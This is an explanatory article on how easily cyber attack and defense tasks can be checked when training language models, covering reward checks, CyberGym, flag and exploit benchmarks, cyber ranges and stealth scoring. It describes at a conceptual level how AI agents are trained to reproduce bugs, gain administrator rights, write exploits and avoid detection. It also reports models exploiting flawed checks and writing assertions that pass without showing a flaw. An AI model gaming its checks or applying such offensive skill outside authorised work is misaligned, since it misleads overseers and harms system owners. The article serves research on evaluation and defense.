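# How easily cyber attack and cyber defense tasks can be checked in AI training

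## How training rewards work, and why attack is said to have clearer ones

Cyber attackers look for flaws in software, break into machines and steal data. Defenders repair the flaws, watch networks for intruders and remove them. AI developers now train language models on tasks from both sides, and much of that training depends on a check, meaning a program or procedure that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Some cyber tasks can be checked in seconds without human help, while others can hardly be checked at all. Some researchers and security writers hold that the tasks that are easy to check are mostly on the attackers' side, and some of them conclude that AI will get better at breaking into systems sooner than at protecting them.

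Five terms come up in almost every cyber task. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. A proof of concept (PoC) is an input that shows the flaw is real by triggering it, such as a malformed file that crashes the program. An exploit uses the flaw to gain something, such as control of the machine. A patch is a change to the code that should remove the flaw. A flag is a secret string that the organizers of an exercise put where only a successful attack should reach it, so anyone who submits it has presumably broken in.

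### The training loop

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The score is called the reward, and it comes from a check of each attempt.

1. The developer sets a task. In one that Xiaomi's engineers describe in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on the company's language model, the model receives a software project and a target bug, and must construct an input that triggers that bug.
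2. The model makes several separate attempts, each a back-and-forth with a computer: the model issues a command, reads the output and issues the next. In *Antares* (2026), a paper on models that locate vulnerabilities in code, the researchers allow up to 15 turns by the model and 15 replies from the environment before a final submission.
3. The check scores each attempt.
4. The training algorithm compares the attempts at the same task and changes the model's parameters slightly, so that the choices in the better attempts become more likely.
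5. The loop starts again with another task, many thousands of times over.

As an example of the fourth step, suppose a model makes eight attempts, one succeeds, and the check gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.125. The successful attempt scores 0.875 above average and each failure scores 0.125 below, so the algorithm reinforces the success and mildly discourages the failures. (Real algorithms also rescale these differences, but this does not change their direction.) If the check wrongly passes one of the failures, which is called a false accept, the average rises to 0.25, two attempts score 0.75 above it, and half of the reinforcement goes to an attempt that did not do the task. If the check instead fails the one attempt that worked, which is called a false reject, all eight score 0 and the algorithm cannot distinguish the success from the failures.

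Xiaomi's engineers want the check to be accurate, deterministic (the same input always gets the same verdict) and cheap to run, because it doubles as the reward. This rules out the popular shortcut of asking a second language model whether the attempt looks successful. They found that such a judge gave different verdicts on the same PoC from one run to the next.

So what does an acceptable check look like? *CyberFactory* (2026), a paper on building cyber tasks from real software, gives one as a formula. Take the program before its repair (call it *b⁻*) and after (*b⁺*), and feed both the same input *x*:

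V(x) = 1 if *x* crashes *b⁻* and does not crash *b⁺*; otherwise V(x) = 0.

This is a differential test, which runs two versions of a program on the same input and compares what they do. Only the target sanitizer failure counts as a crash. A sanitizer is instrumentation that developers build into a program to stop it and report when it misuses memory. The second half of the formula should screen out inputs that crash the program for an unrelated reason. *CyberFactory* presents the result as an objective signal that needs no human supervision.

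Xiaomi's engineers found two problems with the same kind of check. If the official repair was incomplete, a correct PoC still crashes the repaired version and the check rejects it. If the two versions also differ in ways unrelated to the bug, those differences can change the verdict. The engineers replaced the comparison with a check based on the type of memory error and the place in the project's code where the crash occurred, both taken from the sanitizer's report on the known bug. Engineers therefore disagree about which check to trust, even on a task that many people would call perfectly checkable.

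### What a noisy check does to training

Even a check that wrongly passes only 5% of failures can give a large share of its rewards to failed attempts if the model rarely succeeds. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed, and the check passes all of those as well as 5% of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 succeed and 900 fail, and the check passes 45 of the failures. It therefore rewards 145 attempts, about 31% of which were failures.

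In general, if *p* is the share of attempts that truly succeed, *a* the false-accept rate and *r* the false-reject rate, the share of failures among the rewarded attempts is

a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + (1 − r)p].

With no false rejects, the formula gives these values:

| Attempts that truly succeed | Failures among rewarded attempts, *a* = 5% | Failures among rewarded attempts, *a* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
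| 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 31% | 8% |
| 1% | 83% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 91% |

The bottom rows matter most, since developers most want progress on hard tasks, where a model rarely succeeds. The same arithmetic applies to intrusion alarms, because very few events on a network are malicious. At any given success rate, false rejects increase the share of failures among the attempts that pass the check. If the check also fails 20% of the good attempts in the 10% row, that share rises from 31% to 36%.

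The harm from a check that wrongly passes 5% of failures depends on which failures it passes. If the errors are random, a real success earns 1 on average and a failure earns 0.05, so training still pushes the model in the right direction, only more slowly. But the check could instead always pass one particular kind of failure, which makes up 5% of failures at the start. That kind earns full reward, so training makes it more common, and the check's error rate rises above 5%.

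A case from 2024 shows such a pattern, though in a test of models and not in training. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, ran language models on a public set of small programs in which the model had to cause a crash through a memory error. They noticed that many of the programs shared a line that deliberately aborted on an unexpected character. Almost any odd input reached that line, and the check counted the resulting crash as a success even though the model had not found the memory error. When they removed the line and ran the tests again, GPT-4 Turbo's score with 20 attempts per problem fell from 0.76 to 0.55, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's barely moved, from 0.60 to 0.58. The models are long out of date, but the result still shows that one flaw in a check can inflate one model's score far more than another's.

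### Wei's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), AI researcher Jason Wei observes that many tasks, such as solving a sudoku, take far longer to do than to check, but fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He also claims that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. In RL terms, he argues, being able to verify solutions amounts to being able to build a training environment.

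Wei breaks verifiability into five properties. The table sets them against two goals, one typical of attack and one of defense.

| Property | What Wei means by it | A working exploit on a test machine | A secure network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | The forbidden action happened or it did not | People disagree about how secure is secure enough |
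| Fast | Checking takes a few seconds | Usually one run of the target program | Evidence of failure may take months to surface |
| Scalable | Many solutions can go through the check at once | Yes, on copies of the target | Only in simulation, and real networks differ |
| Low noise | The verdict tracks the quality of the solution closely | Mostly, apart from errors like those above | A quiet month can mean safety or an unnoticed intruder |
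| Continuous reward | Solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed | No | Only with weights that a designer picks |

The exploit lacks the fifth property because it either works or does not, so a model that never succeeds gets no hint that it is getting closer. For pass-or-fail tasks, Wei suggests averaging over many examples, which gives a smooth measure of progress, but each attempt is still scored only as a pass or a fail.

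Wei's main evidence for the law is that most of the tests researchers have proposed for AI are easy to check and that AI has since solved them. His remark that tests without the first four properties would struggle to become popular weakens this evidence. If hard-to-check tasks seldom become benchmarks, the benchmarks AI has beaten will mostly be easy to check, whatever the true cause of progress. Wei also gives no unit for verifiability, so "proportional" is a figure of speech. The law seems hard to dispute as a description of what RL needs, but as a forecast of which skills will advance fastest, it is a plausible conjecture.

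Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to verify, which matters a good deal for defense. Writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests beforehand can turn a task that was tedious to check into one that a program checks at once.

### One example against every attack

Attack is said to have clearer rewards because an attacker needs only one attack that succeeds against the system, and a candidate is easy to test by running it. A defender needs every possible attack to fail, including those nobody has thought of. Even a thousand failed attacks do not prove that the system is secure, because the next one might work.

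The logic is older than the current interest in AI. *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, written by Cormac Herley at Microsoft Research in 2016, argues that an observer can declare a system insecure after watching it fail, but no observation can certify an arbitrary system as secure. The claim that a system needs a particular safeguard to be secure is therefore unfalsifiable, because refuting it would require showing that a system without the safeguard is secure. As a result, mistaken security advice can persist for a very long time.

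*The verification asymmetry*, an April 2026 essay by Hamidreza Saghir, applies this logic to RL and contains the fullest version of the argument. Offensive tasks involve finding out whether a vulnerability exists, while defensive tasks involve finding out whether any threat remains. RL needs a way to score each attempt, and on the offensive side running the exploit gives an immediate and unambiguous result. For the defensive side, Saghir gives the example of an agent that examines a security alert and reports "all clear". It is unclear what reward the agent should get, because at that moment a correct all-clear looks exactly like a missed attack. The mistake may be discovered only months later, when stolen data turns up for sale.

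The attack half of the argument has broader support, including from people who do such work for a living. Glazunov and Brand wrote in 2024 that vulnerability discovery can be set up so that a program verifies solutions "with absolute certainty", which they considered key to reliable tests. Their own aborting line shows that this certainty covers the crash but not its cause. In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington policy institute, Caleb Withers observed that developers can often score the finding and exploiting of vulnerabilities automatically and at scale, which gives good training signals. The essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), by a former professional vulnerability finder, calls exploit outcomes "straightforwardly testable success/failure trials".

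Sean Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026) explains why exploits are easy to check. An exploit gives someone an ability they should not have, so the check is to run it and see whether they now have that ability. In his hardest experiment, an AI agent took just over three hours and about $50 to produce an exploit that a program could then confirm by running it, which is an example of Wei's asymmetry. *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, a blog post from an institute at the Austrian university JKU, adds that this check limits the harm when the model is wrong. If the model reports a vulnerability that does not exist, its proof of concept (PoC) will not trigger anything, and only computing power is wasted. If the model does not have to supply a PoC, human reviewers have to deal with the false reports.

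*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026), which examines the simulated networks where RL researchers train defenders, argues that cyber defense does not naturally present a single RL task. The defender almost never knows the full state of the network, users and attackers keep changing their behavior, and security goals are hard to express as one number. Designers assign numbers anyway, and the paper gives an example: −2 when a host (a machine on the network) is compromised, −1 for restoring a host, and +0.1 for taking no action.

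Changing those numbers can change which action is best. Suppose, to simplify, that restoring a machine always prevents the compromise. An agent that puts the probability of a compromise at *q* expects 0.1 − 2q from doing nothing and −1 from restoring the machine, so it should restore only when *q* exceeds 55%. If the penalty for a compromise changes from −2 to −4, the threshold drops to 27.5%. The right penalty depends on what the machine does and how much harm an hour without it would do. The result of an exploit check is a fact about a program, whereas this reward depends on somebody's judgment about acceptable risk, so an agent can maximize it perfectly and still defend badly.

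### What the logic covers

The contrast between one example and every attack holds for the defender's overall goal, but most defensive work comes in smaller pieces, such as Saghir's "all clear." Whether a particular alert came from an attack is a question about a single event, and it has a definite answer. The agent's trainers lack that answer when they need it because they have no ground truth, meaning a record of what really happened. Ground truth can in principle be supplied, for example by trainers who stage the attack themselves and so know the answer.

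*Antares* gives a defensive task the kind of clear check that attack tasks are said to have. The agent must locate a known flaw in a body of code, which helps a defender who has to repair it. A program computes the whole reward, with no learned judge, from how well the agent located the flaw and how properly it used its tools. The check is possible because someone already knew where the flaw was.

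In *Winning the AI Cyber Race*, Sergej Epp agrees that attack tasks come with yes-or-no checks and that most defensive tasks, such as sorting alerts or assessing a supplier's security, are hard to verify. But he wants defenders to build the missing checks. A decoy password gives a clear signal when someone uses it, because no honest user would. Replaying a recorded attack shows whether a detection rule fires. A company can write "this storage must not be public" as a rule and have a program test it. None of these checks proves that a network is secure. Saghir compares such bounded tests to engineering, where nobody can prove that a bridge will never fail, but an engineer can show that it bears a given load under given conditions.

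Some attack tasks are also hard to check. Heelan excludes several parts of an intrusion from his ideal case, including moving through a victim's network and keeping access to it, because the agent has to search inside the real environment, where one wrong step can end the whole operation. Stealth is hard to check because it requires something to be true of every defender who might be looking. Fernando Montenegro (2026) also points out in *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, a note from the analyst firm Futurum, that a successful exploit proves a system is exploitable, but a failed one never proves it is safe.

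### Two claims in one argument

The argument usually makes two claims without separating them, that attack tasks are easier to check than defense tasks and that AI models will therefore improve faster at attack. Researchers can test the first claim by measuring how often the check for each task gives the wrong result. The second is a forecast about training, and it also requires that the difficulty of checking is what limits defensive skill and that what a model learns from attack tasks is of little use in defense.

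The writers differ in how much they claim. Herley writes about security claims in general, not training. Glazunov and Brand wanted reproducible tests. Withers makes the first claim and says that good training signals will drive progress, but he gives other reasons why AI may come to favor attackers, including the growing cost of running the best models over everything a defender has to protect. Epp goes furthest and says flatly that offense is winning because of verifiability. Saghir makes the second claim conditionally, saying that offensive capability will improve faster if offense has the tighter learning loop. He adds, as a counterweight, that defenders can use offensive agents on their own systems.

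Montenegro, whose firm sells research and advice to security vendors, calls the gap structural and says better models will not close it. His forecast is milder than his title. He expects more capable models to widen the gap "about as often as they narrow it", which, taken literally, means no overall trend.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Andrew Lohn, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also describes a tight feedback loop between AI training and cyber use, but attributes it to the whole domain rather than to attack alone. Because cyber work is digital, operations, experiments and self-play all generate data. Lohn considers how AI would affect nine arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one, and finds the field too varied for a single answer. According to CSET's summary, defenders could gain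 more than attackers if AI hardens systems reliably and defenders keep up with new discoveries.

### Questions to put to any check

The first claim can only be settled task by task. Four questions cover most of what matters when designing a check or deciding whether to trust one.

1. **What does it prove?** A crash proves that the program stopped. It does not prove that the model found the flaw in question, or that an attacker could gain anything by it. David Brumley (2026), in *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, a talk by the chief AI officer of the security company Bugcrowd, argues that RL for cybersecurity needs more than a reward for crashes. It needs targets that behave the same way every time, proof that a program can run, and graders that can tell a new discovery from a repeat.
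2. **What does it wrongly accept, and what does it wrongly reject?** A single error rate is not enough. The rate has to be read against the success rate of the model in training, as in the table above, and someone should look at the false accepts to see whether they share a pattern that a model could learn.
3. **What does it cost?** The price of one run is the smaller part. Xiaomi's engineers could train on bug reproduction at scale because OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source software automatically, had already supplied tens of thousands of manually confirmed bugs, a volume that they say no other security task can match. For a task without such a stock, somebody has to prepare and confirm each case before the cheap check exists.
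4. **How soon does the answer come?** The RL loop described above needs a score before it can adjust anything. A sanitizer report arrives as soon as the program crashes. News of a missed intrusion may arrive half a year later, by which time the training run is over.

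## Checking an attack that has a defined goal

An attack has a defined goal when its designer can write down beforehand what the attacker must make happen. The easiest such goal is to crash a program through a known flaw. Retrieving a flag from a system is usually harder, and making a program do something it should not be able to do is harder still. A computer can check each of these in seconds or minutes. Preparing the targets and letting the model make its attempts take more resources than the checking.

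### Triggering a known bug

Several research groups train or test models on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. According to Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, its creators took bugs from OSS-Fuzz and searched each project's history for the change that fixed the bug, to get the program's code from before and after the fix. A language model then turned the developers' note on the fix into a short description of the bug. In the standard setting, an agent (a language model that can run commands) receives this description and the unfixed source code, which averages about 390,000 lines, and has to produce an input that triggers the bug.

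The check is a differential test like the one in *CyberFactory*: the input must crash the unfixed version but not the fixed one.

The second half of that condition matters because large C and C++ programs can crash in dozens of ways, as Xiaomi's engineers note in *MiMo-V2.6*. In *Mastermind* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training a model to plan bug reproduction, GPT-5.5 had eight independent attempts at each of 200 CyberGym tasks. It fully reproduced the bug in 126 tasks. In another 20, its best result was a crash that the check rejected because the input also crashed the fixed version or the program failed in the wrong place. A check that accepted any crash would have counted all 146 tasks as successes, though about one in seven was doubtful.

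Using the fixed version also introduces the two errors that Xiaomi's engineers found. Incomplete fixes make the check reject good inputs, and unrelated changes between the versions can make its result wrong. An input that triggers the wrong bug passes if the developers happened to remove that bug too, and a correct input fails if a new, unrelated fault makes the fixed version crash on it.

Du and colleagues found three tasks among their 200 that may suffer from such errors. No attempt at these tasks had passed, so they submitted the reference solutions that come with CyberGym, and these also crashed both versions. They suggest that the fix may not isolate the described bug, or that the check may be too coarse. They looked for such cases only among the unsolved tasks, so 1.5% is a minimum for this sample.

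A training task that rejects every input wastes computing power but doesn't teach the model anything wrong. Partly fixing such a task can do more harm. If the check accepts inputs that trigger the bug one way but rejects inputs that trigger it another way, the training algorithm reinforces the first approach and discourages the second, although both are correct.

### A check that needs the defender's fix

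CyberGym's check depends on a defender's patch. Until someone writes the patch, there is no patched version to run, and any mistake in the patch becomes a mistake in the attacker's reward. In this case, the clear signal that is supposed to favor attack therefore depends on a correct patch, and writing one is a defensive task that is hard to check.

*PoCo* (Andersson, Hobbelhagen and colleagues, 2026) has the same dependence with smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. Its agent reads an auditor's description of a flaw and writes a test that demonstrates it. The test contains assertions, statements that must hold for it to pass, such as "the attacker paid less than the required fee". A well-formed test compiles and passes on the flawed contract. The researchers then run it on the developers' patched version and count it as correct if at least one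 assertion now fails.

This second run changed the results considerably. Across 23 flaws and three language models, the agent produced 50 well-formed tests in 69 runs, but only 32 counted as correct. A model that writes its own assertions can write some that pass without demonstrating the flaw.

Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a correct patch, but they argue that it also works with an incomplete one because it requires only one assertion to fail. That seems right when the patch blocks part of what the PoC does. But if the PoC uses a variant of the attack that the patch misses entirely, every assertion still passes and the method labels a working exploit incorrect. The method can also label an exploit that doesn't work correct, since an assertion may fail because the patch changed something unrelated to the attack. When the patch changes the contract so much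 that the test no longer compiles, the researchers use manual analysis.

Patches of this quality are scarce. The researchers used a language model to rank 3,814 audit findings, then inspected the top 100 by hand, allowing an hour to get each project running. Only 23 findings remained after this screening.

### Matching the crash instead

Xiaomi's engineers compare each new crash with the sanitizer's report on the original crash, without using the fixed version. The type of memory error must match, for example a heap buffer overflow, in which the program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory. The location must also match, which they define as the topmost entry in the chain of function calls that belongs to the project's own code. A program compares the type and location as plain text.

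They also base the task description on the same report, so it gives the model the exact type of error and the function in which the crash must occur. They say CyberGym's descriptions are often too broad, such as "buffer overflow in libxml2", and sometimes wrong. A model could satisfy such a description with a crash that the check rejects, and would then get no reward for following its instructions. This has the same effect on training as a wrong verdict, though the fault is in the description.

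The replacement can fail too. It accepts a crash in only one function, but the same flaw may crash a program in different functions depending on the input. It also can't distinguish two flaws of the same type in the same function. The engineers give no error rate for either check, so their case for the replacement is that it avoids certain kinds of error and always gives the same verdict for the same crash.

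They chose this task for training partly because OSS-Fuzz had tens of thousands of confirmed bugs, and partly because they see the task as a foundation for harder offensive work, including exploit development. The new check no longer needs a correct patch, but it still uses the results of defensive work, since OSS-Fuzz exists to help developers repair their software.

The compute needed for each check matters at the scale of their training. Cyber tasks make up 4% of a training batch of 1,568 tasks, and the model attempts each task 16 times, so every step produces about 1,000 cyber attempts to check. Comparing two short strings for each attempt takes almost no compute. Running the attempts is far more expensive. According to Yan, the original CyberGym evaluation, which covered 11 models, used more than $40,000 in fees for commercial models and 1,000 hours on data-center graphics processors.

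A pass shows that the model can build an input that reaches a particular flaw, which is well short of exploiting it. With corrected environments, Xiaomi's smaller model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, scored 95.1% on CyberGym's crash check, and the larger MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 94.0%. On ExploitGym, where the model has to turn a crash into control of the program, Pro scored 17.8%, about three times Flash's 6.0%.

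### Capturing a flag

A flag check compares the string the agent submits with the secret the organizers planted. Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions, gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Unlike a sanitizer, which detects mainly memory errors, a flag check works for almost any kind of flaw, because the result doesn't depend on how the agent got in.

Ignoring the agent's method is also the main weakness of a flag check. A match proves that the agent has the secret, normally because it broke in, but it may have taken a shortcut that the designer overlooked. A fixed flag from a public competition may even appear in a model's training data. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) avoid the training-data problem by generating a new random secret for every run. They put it in a file that only the machine's administrator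 can read, and the agent starts from an ordinary user account.

CVE-Bench extends the idea to goals other than reading a secret. It uses 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications, and Yan lists eight outcomes that its grader checks for, including altered data, a login with administrator rights and an application that no longer responds. Any one of them counts as success. Each vulnerability took 5 to 24 hours of human work to reproduce and package, so the full set took between 200 and 960 hours to prepare before a program could check the first attempt.

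A flag also doesn't test whether an agent can recognize that a system has no usable flaw, a skill that matters in real security work. Every test machine in the study by Normann and colleagues was vulnerable. They note that their test rejects unsupported claims of success but does not measure false reports of vulnerabilities or whether the agent knows when to stop on a well-protected machine.

### Using flags to train a model

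Developers can use a flag in training without reinforcement learning (RL). They let a model attempt many tasks, keep the runs that a check confirms, and use supervised fine-tuning to train a model to imitate them. Normann and colleagues note that CTF-Dojo, a system that trains agents for capture-the-flag exercises, trains them this way on runs verified by execution. If the check wrongly accepts a run, one bad example enters the training set, whereas RL can make the same mistake more common as training goes on.

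Normann and colleagues used imitation and then RL to train a small model with 4 billion parameters. The model first imitated 2,000 successful runs by a stronger model, because RL can reinforce success only if the model sometimes succeeds. Before training, the small model gained administrator rights within 20 rounds in 40.8% of test runs. (A round is one call to the model plus the commands it issues.) Imitation raised this share to 79.2%, and RL then raised it to 93.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating verified runs.

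The researchers compared four rewards for the RL stage. The simplest gave +1 if the agent obtained administrator rights and −1 if it did not, with a small deduction for commands that the system could not execute. The others added a bonus for successful runs that used fewer rounds, less computing time or both. Every 100 training steps, the researchers tested the model on practice machines with passwords, file names and other details that it had not seen in training. Before RL, the model succeeded on these machines within 20 rounds in 76% of runs.

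| Reward | Success at the selected checkpoint | Success after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 88% | 83% |
| Outcome and bonus for fewer rounds | 90% | 75% |
| Outcome and bonus for less computing time | 90% | 87% |
| Outcome and both bonuses | 87% | 79% |

With the outcome-only reward, success rose from 76% to 88% within 200 steps and later fell to 83%, while success on the training machines stayed high. Normann and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the particular machines the model trained on. The five-point fall is weak evidence by itself, because it is about one standard error with 100 runs per figure, and the researchers had picked the 88% checkpoint for its high score. But success fell under all four rewards, and the 15-point drop with the round bonus is hard to explain by chance.

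As far as the paper shows, the secret-file check was accurate throughout, so a better check would not have prevented the decline, but more varied machines might have. The round bonus did extra harm because it rewarded agents for trying familiar exploits before they had seen any evidence for them, which works only on machines that resemble the training set.

In the final test, the model made 120 runs on 12 scenarios that the researchers had kept out of training. It failed eight times, all on the one family of weaknesses that training had deliberately omitted, where it succeeded in two of ten attempts. Training cost an estimated $121, so a team with a reliable flag can afford to repeat the experiment on a wider range of machines.

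### Producing a working exploit

Heelan tested whether AI agents could write exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. He verified each exploit by checking whether it made QuickJS do something it normally cannot do. In some scenarios, the exploit had to open a command shell, a program that accepts instructions for the whole machine. His test program waited for a network connection on the same computer, ran QuickJS with the exploit, and sent a command that would make the connection if a shell had opened. QuickJS normally cannot make network connections or start other programs, so a connection proved that the exploit worked.

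The check is therefore reliable only if the event cannot happen without an exploit. A designer can make this more likely by removing other ways to cause the event. Heelan removed all of QuickJS's own functions for accessing files and the operating system in his hardest scenario, where the agent had to write a given text to a given place on the disk.

The agents, built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, produced more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Most solutions took less than an hour, and a full-length run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The run that solved the hardest scenario cost $50, but it was one of four run in parallel, so the true cost was closer to $150. Checking adds little to these costs, but the price of each attempt limits how many a developer can afford in training.

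Heelan notes that QuickJS has at most a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and that the exploits used known gaps in the protections rather than new ways to defeat them. His verifier confirms only that one exploit works against one build under stated protections, so it does not show that the same agent would succeed against a browser.

ExploitGym uses a flag to check exploits. Each of its 898 tasks supplies a real vulnerability and an input that triggers it, and the agent can read the flag only by running code that it has no permission to run. According to Yan, ExploitGym also used two language models to read the run records and confirm that the agent had used the intended vulnerability, and the models agreed 94% of the time across 313 tasks. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, since both models can make the same mistake. The flag shows only whether the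 agent got in, so a developer who wants to reward the use of a particular flaw needs another check.

A check on a smart contract attack can measure how much the attack took. SCONE-Bench copies a blockchain as it was when a real theft occurred and lets the agent attack the copy. The agent succeeds if it ends with at least 0.1 Ether or BNB more than it started with, depending on the blockchain. A developer could also rank successful exploits by the amount taken. This would provide the kind of graded signal that is on Wei's list and that most exploit checks lack, though an agent that takes nothing would get no guidance from it.

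Some researchers score exploits without running them. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), models write an exploit from public information about a vulnerability, and a language model grades the text on eight criteria that cover correctness, safety and reproducibility. Fine-tuning a small model raised its quality scores by more than 42.5%. This method can cover a wide range of vulnerabilities because it needs no working copy of the vulnerable system, whereas CyberGym covers mostly memory errors in C and C++. But the scores are a language model's ratings of the text, so a higher score doesn't show that more of the exploits work.

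### Credit for partial progress

A pass-or-fail check cannot rank a group of attempts that all fail or all pass, so Xiaomi's training software discards such groups. On a hard task, a developer may therefore run 16 long attempts and be unable to train on any of them.

Du and colleagues judged CyberGym's yes-or-no verdict too sparse for RL. They train a planner model to write a short strategy for reproducing a bug, and a separate agent, which they do not train, carries it out. Each attempt earns points for the furthest milestone it reaches. The training algorithm uses the logarithm of one plus those points, which shrinks the gaps between high scores.

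| Milestone | Points | Reward after the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Built an input file | 1.5 | 0.92 |
| Submitted it to the checking server | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Server accepted the file | 4.0 | 1.61 |
| Caused the wrong crash | 8.0 | 2.20 |
| Reproduced the target bug | 12.0 | 2.57 |

(The full scale also has a step for locating the flawed code and one for running the target without a crash.)

The researchers chose the points so that full success would dominate, with the last step worth 4 points. The logarithm undoes much of this, because a wrong crash still earns 86% of the full reward. Suppose one of eight attempts reproduces the bug, three cause the wrong crash and four only get a file accepted. Ignoring the small adjustments for length and timeouts, the average reward is 1.95. The success scores 0.62 above the average and each wrong crash 0.25 above it, so the three wrong crashes together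 receive more reinforcement than the success.

In practice, the planner did not drift towards wrong crashes. In tests with three agents on 200 tasks each, full reproductions rose from 352 out of 600 with an untrained planner to 431 with the trained one, and tasks that ended in a wrong crash fell from 62 to 35. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the success rate rose from 72.5% to 84.5%. This comparison measures the effect of the training as a whole, which included imitation of earlier runs, so it does not isolate the contribution of the milestones.

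Training still took a lot of agent time, even with milestones. The planner produces 16 strategies for each task, so one pass over the 260 training tasks requires 4,160 attempts by the agent. At nearly seven minutes each, the attempts would take about 470 hours if run one after another.

The reliability of the extra credit depends on how each step is verified. In *Mastermind*, the server that runs the input confirms the later milestones, but the earlier ones are judged from the record of what the agent did. ExploitBench, which covers 41 bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine, has five levels, from reaching the flawed code to taking full control, and the agent can have its files run against prepared copies of the program. Designing such levels requires knowing the stages of the attack in advance. Normann and colleagues considered rewarding intermediate steps for their Linux task but decided against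 it because they had no reliable way to verify progress across different kinds of weakness. Instead, they taught the individual steps in the imitation stage and rewarded only the one event they could confirm.

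## Attack goals that are hard to check automatically

A crash, a captured flag or a working exploit gets an attacker in, but most attackers want more than access. A spy has to stay in a network for months without anyone noticing, and a criminal group has to pick a victim that will pay. A program can't easily check either of these, so only some attack tasks have clear rewards.

Heelan, whose exploit experiment had such a clear check, sets two conditions for what he calls the industrialization of a hacking task, where an organization's results depend on how much AI computing it can buy rather than on how many hackers it employs. First, an AI agent must be able to search for a solution without human help, in an environment with suitable tools. Second, it must be able to verify its solution quickly, accurately and without human help. He considers exploit development the ideal case.

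Heelan thinks some other tasks fit less well. An agent can develop an exploit on its own copy of the target and fail many times at no risk. It can't fully rehearse gaining initial access, moving through a network, keeping access to it or stealing data, so a mistake in these tasks can be final. Heelan says his experiments provide less information about them, though he doesn't think they are out of reach. He suggests watching whether companies manage to sell agents that keep a company's online services running unaided. That job is similar because an agent could also do irreversible harm, for example by deleting the main database. If companies succeed in selling such agents, he would expect the same models to automate more of an intrusion.

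### What cyber ranges leave out

Researchers test whole intrusions in a cyber range, a simulated network where they can score attacks or defenses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a range called The Last Ones, whose 32 steps run from first reconnaissance to full control of a company network. Counting completed steps is a fast and accurate check. However, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, acknowledges that AISI's ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools. AISI also imposed no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, so an agent trained there would have no incentive to avoid detection.

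AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest as of December 2026 is Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted route for the agent to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The agent must recover a stored form of an administrator's password, which again serves as a kind of flag. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Zero Energy has automated protection software on its machines but no security team and no human or AI to respond to an incident. It also lacks real users, cloud identity services and the outdated systems that real companies accumulate. After two OpenAI models solved the range, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security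 Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reported.

In the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) want future tests to include active defenders. They warn that such tests cost much more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. This makes the results awkward to use as a training reward, because the same attack could succeed against a weak team and fail against a strong one.

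### Remaining unnoticed

To check stealth, a program would have to observe everything the defenders know, including what an analyst might find in old records months later, but a test contains only the detectors its designers installed. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an exercise in which AISI let models attack a staging copy of its own research platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one recognized some of it as anomalous. The agent would therefore have passed a stealth check built on the basic system but might have failed one built on the advanced system.

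Some researchers ask language models to judge stealth instead. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) tested eight models on 14 simulated services, each with a careful and a reckless way to reach a flag. A program checks whether the agent captured the flag, then three language models read the full record of the run and vote on whether the agent gave itself away. Agents captured the flag in 68% of 771 runs, but they both captured it and passed the vote in only 44%. The best model did both in 53.8% of its runs.

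The judges cost about eight cents a run and agreed unanimously in 88% of cases, but nobody knows how accurate they are. Dawson and Wood point out that agreement shows consistency rather than accuracy, and they have not yet compared the verdicts with those of human experts or detection software. All three judges are also among the eight tested models, so they may share the agents' blind spots. In one task, agents found the flag in 70% of runs, but the judges marked all of those runs as failures. Dawson and Wood inspected the records and blamed the agents' use of identifiable infrastructure, but only a comparison with real detectors could show whether a defender would have noticed.

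The vote also covers more than stealth. An agent can fail for deleting a client's data, which is bad conduct in an authorized test whether or not anyone notices. The judges read the agent's commands, whereas a defender sees only the traces those commands leave. The instructions never mentioned stealth, so the scores show how the models behave by default, not how stealthy they could be if asked. Dawson and Wood hypothesize, but do not test, that training rewards success without penalizing the traces an agent leaves.

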